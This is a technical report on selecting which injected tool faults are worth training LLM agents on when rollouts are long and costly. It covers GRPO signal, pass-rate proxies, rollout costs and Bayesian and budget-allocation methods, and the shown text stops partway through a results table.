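# Estimating which faults are worth training on when agent runs are long and costly

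## What makes a fault informative, and why it is expensive to find out

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest copes. Engineers have long practised it on computer systems and live web services. Researchers now also use it to train language-model agents, which depend on outside tools that time out, change without notice or return wrong data. An agent learns nothing from faults it already copes with or has no way past. Identifying the useful faults normally means running the agent many times under each one, and a single run can take dozens of tool calls. The problem is how to find these faults without using more compute on the search than on the training.

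### Agents, rollouts and faults

A tool-using agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out its requests. The model writes a message. If the message contains a tool call (the name of a function, with arguments), the program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the conversation again and writes its next message. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) represents such a run as a sequence of triples, each consisting of a state, the action the agent takes in it, and the resulting observation. A rollout is one complete run, from the first prompt to the final check.

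In the retail part of τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an agent handles customer service for an online shop, and a second language model plays the customer. *CAST* (2026) counts 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. Suppose a customer wants to cancel one order and send another to a new address. The agent asks who the customer is, looks up the account, fetches both orders, reads their status, confirms the details, calls the cancellation tool, calls the address tool and reports back. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes, a script then checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent told the customer everything the task asked for. If either check fails, the rollout fails, even if the first thirty calls went well.

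A fault is a deliberate disturbance of the agent's environment. Injecting one needs no change to the model, because a wrapper around the tools can do it. In the pseudo-code of *ReliabilityBench* (2026), the wrapper draws a random number at each call and uses it to pick a fault or none. It then either returns an error message in place of the tool's answer, or runs the tool and alters what comes back, or lets the call through untouched. For the shop agent, three faults might be:

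- The cancellation tool returns a timeout. In *Bench2Robust* (2026) a call that times out never executes, so the order is still open and the agent can safely try again.
- The order lookup rejects the argument "order_id" as unknown, as if a software update had renamed it. The agent has to work out what the tool now expects.
- The order lookup succeeds and returns a price that is 40% too high. No error message appears, and the agent can find the mistake only by checking the figure against something else.

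In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on multi-step tasks, injecting faults of these three kinds and a fourth in which a tool disappears. The agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and in 26.8% when nothing was wrong. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool cut that agreement to 39.9%, while under the other three faults it stayed within ordinary run-to-run variation. The faults were mild, since each occurred once and later calls worked normally. Still, a trainer who had given all four equal time would have spent most of it on faults that hardly changed the final state.

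Most training with faults chooses them at random. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, logged 177,700 tool returns, found 24,510 errors among them, sorted these into eight families, and replaced tool returns during training with failures drawn evenly from the families. *Bench2Robust* leaves 60% of calls clean and spreads the rest over nine failure types. Faults could instead be weighted by how often they occur in deployment, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) does for testing, with timeouts at 30% and empty responses at 2%. That suits a test of reliability, but the agent may have mastered a common fault long ago. Training with faults can also hinder learning, as in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), where random "tool not available" errors at a 10% rate made a small model learn more slowly and less steadily.

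### Learning from a pass or a fail

An agent's policy is its behaviour under its current weights. Reinforcement learning runs the policy on a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the weights to make the actions in well-scored attempts more likely. A final check like the shop's gives a score of 1 or 0. The pass rate, p, is the probability that the current policy completes a given task under a given fault.

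A score of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. The most common remedy for agents is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task with one another. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, set out the loop. The policy produces a group of n rollouts on one task, the check gives each a reward r, and each rollout receives an advantage:

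A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the agent's actions in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. For a group of eight on the same task and the same fault, the formula gives these values:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no successes | 0 |
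| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

The top and bottom rows matter most for choosing faults. When all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the outcome reward gives no gradient, or direction in which to change the weights. The same happens when all eight pass. In both cases, the compute for eight long runs is wasted. Only mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, provide a training signal. In the row with a single success, that rollout carries seven times the weight of any failure, even if it succeeded by luck.

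If rollouts succeed independently with probability p, a group of n contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ. For a group of eight, that is 99% at a pass rate of 50% and 34% at a pass rate of 5%. At the 5% pass rate, a group of 32 raises it to 81%. So a fault on which the agent fails all eight rollouts may be hopeless or may only need a larger group. Pu and colleagues trained with groups of 32 and kept the hardest tasks, which earlier work had dropped as harmful. Dropping them lowered the score on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, by 6.0 points, though the team ran each variant only once.

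Dong and colleagues form groups differently, running most rollouts in a group with working tools and a few with faults. Even a fault that makes the agent fail every time then produces a contrast, but only with runs that didn't have the fault. In this report, "mixed group" always means a group with mixed results on the same task under the same fault.

### Informativeness and its stand-ins

The informativeness of a fault is how much training on it would improve the agent. To observe it directly, a trainer would train one copy of the agent with the fault and one without, then compare the two on fresh tasks. The main training run of Pu and colleagues took about 2,690 GPU-hours. One run of that size for each of 200 faults would take 538,000, and the answers would hold only for that starting policy and that mix of other training material. In practice everyone uses a proxy, and six are in play:

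- Learnability is p(1−p), the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time.
- Regret is the gap between the best return (total reward) achievable under a fault and the return the current policy gets.
- Value error is the difference between the return that a learned value function, a model that forecasts reward from a given point in a run, predicts and the return that follows.
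- Predicted difficulty is an estimate of how hard a task will be, made before any rollout, such as the one Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, compute from task descriptions.
- Fault effect is the pass rate without the fault minus the pass rate with it, close to the performance gap that *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) uses to decide when to make the faults harder.
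- A recovery score grades how well the agent detects and repairs the damage of a fault, apart from whether it finishes the task.

Each of these measures can diverge from the target. For example, a fault that makes the agent fail purely by chance half the time has the highest possible learnability, but the agent can't learn anything from it.

### What the runs cost

Suppose the shop agent has 200 candidate faults, and each rollout takes 40 tool calls and about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Running one group of eight rollouts per fault then takes 1,600 rollouts, 64,000 tool calls and about 160 million tokens before the trainer has selected any faults. A list of 200 is modest, since 15 tools and the nine failure types of *Bench2Robust* already make 135 pairs, and each pair could occur early or late in the run.

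That budget covers one task per fault. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks, and trying every fault on every task would take 184,000 rollouts and 18.4 billion tokens. Some of these rollouts would be wasted because the fault would never fire. In Kraishan's trials, the two faults that targeted a particular tool fired in only 71% and 74% of runs, because in the others the agent never made the call that triggers them.

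Recent measurements suggest that the sizes in the example are ordinary. *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) logged 32,370 rollouts of two mid-sized open models on office work such as payroll and planning. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 as a telephone company's support agent. At the high end, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 models on 46 long command-line projects.

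| Source | Mean length of a rollout | Mean tokens | Time or money per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | 42.5 turns | about 13,400, each counted once | about 37 GPU-seconds, training included |
| Hao and colleagues | 42.1 tool calls | 84,293, each counted once | not given |
| Vatsa and Eiers | 16 to 17 model calls | 233,000 to 246,000, with re-reading | $0.43 to $0.49; 78 to 87 seconds of customer waiting |
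| Li and colleagues | 239 turns | 9.8 million, with re-reading | $10.79; 88.9 minutes |

The token figures differ partly because people count tokens differently. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the whole history goes back into the model at every turn, so input dominates the cost even when the provider discounts repeated text. If a record grows evenly to 84,000 tokens over 28 turns, roughly the average in *Interlock*, the model reads about 1.2 million tokens in total. The running example's figure of 100,000 includes each token only once, so the real bill is higher.

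Run lengths also have a long tail that averages obscure. Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task differed up to 30-fold in tokens. *Libra* (2026) reports that the longest 10% of rollouts took over half of the total rollout time, leaving faster workers idle until the slow ones finished. Screening for faults may well produce runs in that tail, because failed runs tend to be long. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), failed rollouts under plain GRPO averaged 34,988 tokens and successful ones 24,592, though harder tasks may account for some of the gap.

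Screening 200 faults once takes 1,600 rollouts. At the telephone-support price, these cost between $690 and $780, which most laboratories would readily pay. At the command-line price, they cost about $17,000 and take 2,400 hours of running time. Repeated screening is the larger problem, because the policy changes with every training step and earlier pass rates describe an older version of the agent. Pu and colleagues used 2,880 rollouts per step, so one screening would add little more than half a step's rollouts. Repeating it before each of their 90 steps would add 144,000 rollouts to a run of 259,200.

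There are six main approaches to scoring faults when runs are expensive. The simplest is to run each fault repeatedly and keep those with mixed results. Pooled and sequential sampling shares results between similar faults and uses each result to choose the next run. Value-error and regret methods select faults where the agent does worse than it could have, or worse than a value function forecast. Prediction scores faults without running the agent, and Krsteski and Meyer put its token use at one twenty-fifth of that needed for runs. Branching restarts the agent from a saved state, with and without the fault, so that only the rest of the run is repeated. Dense recovery scores aim to get more information from each rollout than a single pass or fail. The approaches differ on four questions: how many runs a usable estimate takes, whether a score reflects the fault or only the task around it, how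 quickly the score goes out of date as the agent learns, and when prediction can replace runs.

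## Running each fault many times and keeping those with mixed results

The simplest way to score a fault is to run the agent under it several times and count the successes. People who favour this approach argue that a fault's training value depends on what the agent can currently do, which can't be determined from a description of the fault. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on an Alibaba agent that operates phones and computers in runs of over 100 steps, describes difficulty as "a dynamic property of the current policy". An agent that fails a task every time today may start to solve it after learning related skills elsewhere. On this view, a fault should be scored by the agent's current pass rate, which requires running the agent to the end of the task and applying the final check.

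### Why a pass rate near 50% gives the strongest signal

The mathematical case rests on the size of the training update. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, derive it for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. After a rollout with reward r (1 or 0), REINFORCE changes the weights in proportion to

g = (r − b) × S

Here S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the agent's actions in that rollout more likely. The baseline b is a reference level for the reward. Setting b to the average reward, which is p for a pass-or-fail task, gives a success the multiplier 1 − p and a failure the multiplier −p. Successes occur with probability p and failures with probability 1 − p, so the expected square of the multiplier is

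p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

which is the learnability of the task. The squared size of the update also depends on S, and here Guo and colleagues need an assumption, which they call bounded score variation. Whether the rollout succeeds or fails, the expected squared length of S has to lie between two positive constants, c_min and c_max. Their Proposition 1 follows:

c_min × p(1−p) ≤ expected squared length of g ≤ c_max × p(1−p)

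The expected squared update is therefore zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and (up to those constants) largest when it succeeds half the time. Since p(1−p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², maximising learnability is the same as aiming for a 50% pass rate.

The proposition covers one kind of task at a time, so ranking faults by p(1−p) also requires similar constants across faults. If the constants differed fourfold, a fault with a 7% pass rate could produce as large an update as one at 50%. Run length could plausibly cause such differences, because S sums contributions from every token the agent writes.

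A large update may also be mostly noise. For a small step, the expected reward rises by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the average gradient. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that learnability, p(1−p), times a factor for S, is an upper limit on that squared length. Training on a question with high learnability may therefore still bring little improvement. For example, a model asked to guess a coin toss is right about half the time, which gives a high score, but training can't improve its guesses. On two sets of maths problems, the correlation between learnability and the squared gradient ranged from 0.13 to 0.71, depending on the training algorithm.

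### How GRPO changes the argument

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weakens the link. *SCOPE* (2026) points out that the squared advantages in any mixed group sum to the group size, so a group of eight runs has the same total whether one or four succeed. Foster and colleagues conclude that the division removes the dependence on learnability. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives a tighter bound for GRPO, proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. That bound still peaks at an even split but falls slowly, and with one success in eight it is 66% of its peak.

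Under GRPO, then, an extreme pass rate does most of its damage by producing uniform groups, in which every rollout gets the same result. The chance of a mixed group falls off much less steeply than p(1−p):

| Pass rate | p(1−p) as a share of its peak | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 12.5% | 44% | 66% |
| 20% | 64% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% |

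*DRIFT* (2026) requires at least 80% of groups to have mixed results, which gives a band of pass rates from 20% to 80%. *SCOPE* uses the same band for average scores. A trainer who uses GRPO has a strong reason to avoid faults with pass rates near 0% or 100%, but a much weaker reason to prefer a fault at 50% to one at 25%.

### How trainers apply the rule

The simplest version filters the questions before training. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching and reading web pages. Before each of two training stages, they ran the current model eight times on every candidate question and kept those it answered correctly one to seven times. They discarded questions it always got right as trivial and those it never got right as impossible or too noisy. This left 10,398 questions for the first stage and 16,199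 for the second. During training, they ran the model on these questions again in new groups of eight runs.

The model's score on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, rose from 55.6% before reinforcement learning to 71.3% after it. During training, accuracy levelled off at 64.7% in the first stage and reached 68.3% in the second. Qu and colleagues credit the second-stage gain to adjusted data and harder questions. But that stage also allowed longer runs and more varied sampling, and they did not train a version without the filter, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown.

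It is easier to estimate how many rollouts the filter used. At eight rollouts each, the questions that survived took about 213,000, and every rejected question added eight more. Training ran for a little over 700 steps of 1,024 rollouts, or about 717,000. Screening therefore added about 30% to the training rollouts, not counting those spent on rejected questions. Qu and colleagues could afford this because they had built a local copy of 32 million web pages. They estimate that the run's 73.2 million tool calls would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 with commercial search and browsing services.

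Guo and colleagues use the pass rate to create tasks instead of filtering them. A second language model, the environment simulator, writes tasks for the agent. After the agent has tried a batch of variations, the simulator receives the reward

exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where p̂ is the share of successes in the batch and β sets how sharply the reward falls away from 50%. Batches more than 0.1 from the target do not count towards the simulator's updates, though the agent can still learn from them. Guo and colleagues also prove that the chance of ranking two task types wrongly shrinks exponentially as rollouts accumulate. Over training, the agent's success rate on simulated tasks went from 13.8% to between roughly 40% and 60%.

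The agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, improved from an average of 33.0% to 53.6% on five benchmarks. Much of that gain could come from having fresh tasks at all, so the better comparison is with a version whose simulator kept writing new tasks but never received the reward. *GenEnv* beat that version by 12.3%. This is the clearest evidence here that aiming for tasks of middling difficulty helps an agent that uses tools, but it comes mostly from short episodes. Guo and colleagues separately scored each step of the tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and each turn in a function-calling benchmark.

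Their p̂ also has the weakness that it averages over a batch of different tasks. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, the batch earns the maximum reward even though the rollouts on each task all have the same result. A trainer who averaged over several faults could make the same mistake, for example by averaging a harmless timeout with a tool that never comes back.

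At every training step, Foster and colleagues draw a pool of questions four times the size of the training batch, have the model try each one eight times, compute p̂(1−p̂) for each, and train on the top quarter. With three algorithms and three sets of maths problems, this reached the ordinary method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. Both gains were smallest with GRPO. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote a single answer per attempt, without tools.

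The method also became less useful as training went on. Once the model was solving nearly 95% of the questions in one training set, a pool four times the batch size no longer contained enough learnable questions, and Foster and colleagues had to double the pool. With a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, they still found plenty of questions with high learnability, but training on them barely improved the model.

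### What the filter throws away

Faults that the agent never survives are the hardest to judge. In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), the starting model failed all three attempts at 17 of 20 especially difficult agent tasks. Keeping only tasks with mixed results would have left three, even though the full set covers abilities that a trainer might most want to teach, such as recovery from failure.

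A model can still learn from such tasks if the reward has more detail than pass or fail. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a fallback signal for groups in which every rollout fails. On one type of ALFWorld task, a small model's success rate rose from 76.4% to 90.9%. Where groups seldom failed completely, the change was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A score of zero out of eight therefore means that the final check gives no signal for that group, but the fault may still be useful for training.

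The Qwen team keeps hard tasks under observation. Tasks with intermediate success rates go into an active pool and get the full number of rollouts. Tasks that the agent can't yet solve go into a monitoring pool, where they get fewer rollouts, and move to the active pool once some succeed. The team also keeps mastered tasks under light observation in case the agent gets worse at them. This suits faults better than filtering them once, because a fault the agent can't solve now may be the most useful one a few hundred training steps later.

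### Whether the scoring runs pay for themselves

Scoring a fault need not take extra rollouts, which is the best reply to the objection about cost. GRPO already requires a group of rollouts on each task, and the same group gives an estimate of the pass rate. Foster and colleagues reuse their eight scoring attempts as training data for the questions they select.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) run 64 rollouts per task and disturb at most half of them, with tool failures or with users who are vague or contradict themselves. Whereas Dong and colleagues compare faulty rollouts with clean ones, Chen and colleagues calculate advantages separately for disturbed and clean rollouts, so the disturbed ones must include both successes and failures. They use the same rollouts to decide when to make a disturbance harder, which they do once it lowers the success rate by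 less than five percentage points. On a noisy version of the retail benchmark, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 31.8% when trained with the same underlying algorithm and no added noise.

If every scoring rollout is also a training rollout, the only wasted rollouts are those in uniform groups. The expected number of rollouts needed for one mixed group of eight is eight divided by the chance that a group is mixed. This is about 8 rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, 10 at 20%, 24 at 5% and over 100 at 1%. The defence is sound for faults that go straight into training, and few rollouts are wasted except at extreme pass rates.

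Dropping a uniform group after its rollouts have finished saves little compute, because the trainer has already run them. Selection saves rollouts only when the trainer uses the results of one step to choose which faults to run in the next. The two pools in the Qwen system work this way, as does *Prompt replay* (2026), which reuses prompts of medium difficulty in later training.

Foster and colleagues' method mainly saves time on updating the weights, rather than on sampling. When they trained on all the samples in the larger pool, the results could rival those of selecting the top quarter, but training took much longer. In their runs with PPO, another policy-gradient method, each iteration took 20 seconds for sampling and 200 for updating the weights, so quadrupling the sampling raised the total only from 220 seconds to 280. With agents, sampling may well take longer than updating. If sampling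 took 200 seconds and updating 20, the larger pool would raise the total from 220 seconds to 820, and training would take longer overall even with 3.3 times fewer steps.

The defence fails when the trainer screens a large pool in advance. Screening the shop agent's 200 faults once takes fewer rollouts than one of Pu and colleagues' training steps, so all 200 groups could go into one update. But trying every fault on every retail task would take about 64 steps' worth of rollouts. By the time the trainer used the last of them, the policy that produced them would be dozens of updates old.

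Qu and colleagues found that even a slight mismatch of this kind hurts training. In one variant, they split each batch of rollouts into several successive updates, so the later updates used data from a slightly older policy. Reward rose faster at first and then declined, and accuracy on GAIA reached 66.8%, compared with 68.9% when each batch was used for only one update. The gap is modest, but the rollouts in that test were only a few updates old. A trainer can therefore reuse about one training step's worth of scoring rollouts as training data. Screening more faults than that requires extra rollouts that serve only the search.

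## Pooling results across faults and choosing each next run

Supporters of the second view also score a fault by the agent's current pass rate, but they object to giving every fault the same number of runs. They argue that earlier results on a fault and on similar faults help narrow down its pass rate, so the remaining runs should go to faults whose pass rates are still uncertain. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the wasted rollouts in a maths model trained with eight rollouts per question. Throughout training, more than 40% of the rollouts added nothing to the update, and by step 1,000 the share had reached about 80%.

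### A running estimate for each fault

For each fault, many of these methods keep a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each pass rate is given the runs so far. Its two parameters act as counts of successes and failures.

1. Before any runs, every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. This starting point, the prior, is Beta(1, 1).
2. After s successes and f failures, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with a mean of (1 + s) / (2 + s + f).
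3. To choose what to run next, the trainer draws one random value from each fault's distribution and treats it as the pass rate. This is Thompson sampling.

Suppose the shop agent succeeds twice in eight runs when the cancellation tool times out. The distribution is then Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 30% and a 90% range from 10% to 55%. If three of the next eight runs succeed, it becomes Beta(6, 12) and the mean rises to 33%.

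Drawing at random, instead of using the mean, gives uncertain faults a chance of being chosen. For a fault with no runs yet, the draw falls between 40% and 60% one time in five. After eight straight failures, it falls in that range about one time in a hundred, so the trainer seldom returns to that fault but never rules it out.

*Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MoPPS, a selection method built on these three steps. At each training step, MoPPS takes a random set of candidate questions, draws a pass rate for each, and trains on the questions whose drawn rates are closest to 50%. It updates the counts with the results of that training, so it needs no separate runs for the search, and it discounts older results because the policy keeps changing.

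MoPPS was compared with dynamic sampling, which runs a larger set of questions and discards the uniform groups. A maths model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 52.0% on five benchmarks after dynamic sampling, which used 2.93 million rollouts, and 51.8% after MoPPS, which used 737,000. Choosing questions at random with 737,000 rollouts gave 48.6%. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, MoPPS needed 21% of the rollouts that dynamic sampling used. The rank correlation between drawn and observed pass rates was only a little over 0.5 at times, so a rough ordering seems to be enough. Running every question in advance to fill in the counts took another 60,000 rollouts and did not raise the final average, which was 51.7%.

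MoPPS keeps separate counts for each question, which works if training returns to the same questions many times. This is harder with faults because there are too many fault-task pairs to revisit often. The shop agent's 200 faults and 115 tasks make 23,000 pairs, while Pu and colleagues' whole training run had 8,100 groups. Even if each group used a different pair, about two thirds of the pairs would still be at Beta(1, 1) when training ended.

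### Borrowing from similar faults

A trainer can fill the gap by pooling, which means using results on one fault to estimate another with the same tool, type or severity. A simple version multiplies odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Suppose the shop agent's runs so far give these figures:

| Fault | Pass rate | Odds | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup times out once | 80% | 4 | |
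| Cancellation tool times out once | 50% | 1 | × ¼ for the tool |
| Order lookup returns a wrong value once | 50% | 1 | × ¼ for the type |
| Order lookup times out three times in a row | 67% | 2 | × ½ for the severity |

The trainer has never run the agent with a cancellation tool that returns wrong values three times in a row. Multiplying the changes gives odds of 4 × ¼ × ¼ × ½ = ⅛, or one success for every eight failures, which is a pass rate of 11%. With 15 tools, nine failure types and three severities, there are 405 such faults, but the method estimates only 25 numbers.

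The prediction can then replace the flat prior. If the trainer gives it as much weight as nine runs, the prior is Beta(1, 8). If the agent then succeeds in four of eight runs, the distribution becomes Beta(5, 12), with a mean of 29%, compared with 50% under a flat prior. The weight given to the family's record therefore matters a good deal when there are few runs.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, pool without fixed categories. A small language model turns each question into 384 numbers, so that similar questions lie close together. For two questions a distance d apart, the similarity is

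exp(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets how far the influence of a result reaches. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that spreads each observation to its neighbours, then updates the log-odds of every question the model has not just tried. Suppose it predicted 50% for a question, log-odds of 0, and the model solves it in six of eight attempts, log-odds of 1.1. If that is the only new result, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 moves by half as much, from 50% to 63%.

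They used these predictions to divide rollouts among questions while training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On one benchmark, the share of exact answers rose from 20.0% to 23.2% with one training algorithm and from 10.4% to 17.6% with another. Predicting and allocating added about 1% to training time on maths. In a separate maths test, replacing the Gaussian process with a simple linear model lowered average accuracy from 9.7% to 7.0%, compared with 3.4% when rollouts were divided equally. Dividing them unequally therefore gave most of the benefit, even with a crude predictor.

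Their update is poorly suited to costly runs because, once the model has tried a question, the latest success rate completely replaces the old estimate. One lucky group of three attempts can therefore erase a long record. Beta counts would change the estimate more gradually.

### Stopping as soon as both results appear

Estimates of this kind help a trainer decide where to start. The trainer can also decide when to stop, for example by ending the runs on a fault once they include a success and a failure. The first rollout succeeds with probability p, and the wait for a failure then averages 1/(1−p) more rollouts. It fails with probability 1−p, and the wait for a success then averages 1/p. The expected total is

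1 + p/(1−p) + (1−p)/p = 1/p + 1/(1−p) − 1

as Li, Chen and colleagues also prove. That is 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 10%. Below about 13% the average exceeds eight, and on a fault with no way past, the runs would never end. In practice there has to be a cap. With a cap of eight, the rule performs as follows:

| Pass rate | Average rollouts, no cap | Average rollouts, cap of eight |
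|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 20.1 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 100.0 | 7.7 |

The capped rule uses 63% fewer rollouts than a fixed eight when a fault's pass rate is 50%, but only 3% fewer when it is 1%. The total saving therefore depends on the mix of faults. If 100 of the shop agent's 200 faults always give the same result, 50 have a pass rate of 10% and 50 have a pass rate of 50%, screening takes about 1,240 rollouts instead of 1,600. Of those 1,240, 800 are spent on the 100 faults that always give the same result.

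With the cap, a fault with a 5% pass rate also produces no successes two times in three, just as it does with a fixed group of eight. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a partial remedy. The model gets several rounds of attempts at each question and stops after the first round with a correct answer. If every round fails, the trainer replaces one failed attempt with a correct answer from earlier in training, if there is one. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) includes a version that keeps sampling until it has a set number of successes. At a 5% pass rate, collecting four successes would take 80 rollouts on average, or 8 million tokens for the shop agent.

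Early stopping also distorts the measured success rate. At a true pass rate of 10%, most sequences end at the first rare success, so the share of successes at stopping averages 21%. *ForkGRPO* (2026) runs a few pilots, adds more only where results vary, and warns that such sampling can be biased. A trainer can use the rule to find faults with mixed results but shouldn't estimate their pass rates from the raw counts.

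Choosing which fault to run next is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each fault is an arm. *Racing Thompson* (2017) describes racing algorithms, which sample every remaining arm once per round and drop the losers until one arm is left. A trainer needs a set of faults, so the thresholding problem in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) is a closer match. The goal in that problem is to find every arm above a given value within a fixed number of trials, misclassifying as few arms as possible. Keeping faults between 20% and 80% would take two thresholds.

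*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies the threshold version to language models. Choosing each next run by its expected benefit took 40% to 67% fewer runs on GAIA, and 20% to 53% fewer on ALFWorld, to reach the same accuracy as taking the tasks in turn. With a threshold of 95%, it saved no runs on a set of harmful requests that the model almost always refused, because the prompts were nearly interchangeable. These tests measured a fixed model, and the savings would probably be smaller for an agent in training, which changes between runs.

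### Dividing a fixed budget

When the total number of rollouts is fixed, the trainer has to decide how many each fault gets, and published rules optimise different quantities. Nguyen and colleagues minimise the variance of the update. For RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the others in its group, the variance from one question is proportional to p(1−p)/(n−1), where p is the question's success rate and n is its number of rollouts. The best allocation is one rollout per question plus a number proportional to √(p(1−p)), so questions with success rates near 50% get the most.

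Li, Chen and colleagues treat the division as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The value of giving n rollouts to a question is

(1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ) × p(1−p)²

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second approximates how much one update would raise the pass rate. It peaks at p = 1/3, so it favours somewhat harder questions.

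Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, keep only the first factor. Their root rule gives m rollouts to a task with predicted pass rate v so as to maximise the sum of 1 − vᵐ − (1−v)ᵐ over all tasks. It may also give a task none. Suppose a trainer has 16 rollouts for four faults and knows their pass rates exactly. With minimum group sizes of three for Nguyen and colleagues, two for *Knapsack RL* and zero for TRACE, the rules divide them like this:

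| Rule | Fault at 50% | Fault at 20% | Fault at 5% | Fault at 1% | Expected mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.69 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.78 |
| *Knapsack RL* | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1.84 |
| TRACE | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1.91 |

All three take rollouts away from the hardest fault. Li, Chen and colleagues soften this by giving any leftover budget to questions the model has never solved. One question could receive up to 93 rollouts. Average scores on maths and science benchmarks rose by 1.9 to 3.8 points across four models at the same total budget. In one of those models, the extra attempts solved only about 5% of the hardest questions, leaving 3,596 of 17,917 training questions unsolved, compared with 3,793 under equal shares.

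These rules fix the numbers before the runs begin. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, instead decide after every rollout, using Beta counts for each question in the batch. If V is the best result the trainer can expect from the current counts, then

V(now) = the largest, over all questions j, of p̂ⱼ × V(one more success on j) + (1−p̂ⱼ) × V(one more failure on j)

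where p̂ⱼ is the mean of question j's distribution. The method works backwards from the last rollout to the first and stores the best choice for every set of counts. During training, the program only has to look up the next question. In their illustration with four questions and 16 rollouts, two questions show both results after two rollouts each and get no more. The other two receive five and seven.

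Accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 11.2 points in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, four datasets and three versions of GRPO. The gains tended to be larger where the questions varied more in difficulty, so the method may help with faults if they vary in the same way. But the table grows very quickly, because N rollouts on B questions give up to N²ᴮ sets of counts by the paper's formula. That is about 4 billion for the small illustration and 8 × 10²⁸ for eight questions with 64 rollouts. A trainer would have to split any realistic list of faults into small batches.

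Their preferred objective is also risky for faults. It maximises the lowest reward variance in the batch, and a fault that is impossible to get past would keep that minimum at zero however many rollouts it received. The rule could therefore keep assigning rollouts to that fault, which is the waste it should prevent.

### What more mixed groups bought in TRACE

TRACE is the fullest test of these ideas on tasks with several turns and tools. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the results of earlier rollouts, predicts the pass rates. In the first stage, the root rule divides complete rollouts among tasks. In the second, TRACE restarts some finished rollouts from an intermediate turn where a new continuation is likely to reverse the result. The resources needed for this branching are a separate question, but all the methods compared had the same rollout budget.

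With Qwen3-8B, the share of mixed groups on maths averaged 26.8% under plain GRPO and 60.6% under TRACE. Accuracy was 70.0% with GRPO and 71.1% with TRACE. TreePO, the third column in the table below, also restarts rollouts partway but chooses the restart points at random.

| Task and model size | Before training | GRPO | TreePO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 8 billion | 65.1 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
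| Maths, 14 billion | 69.0 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
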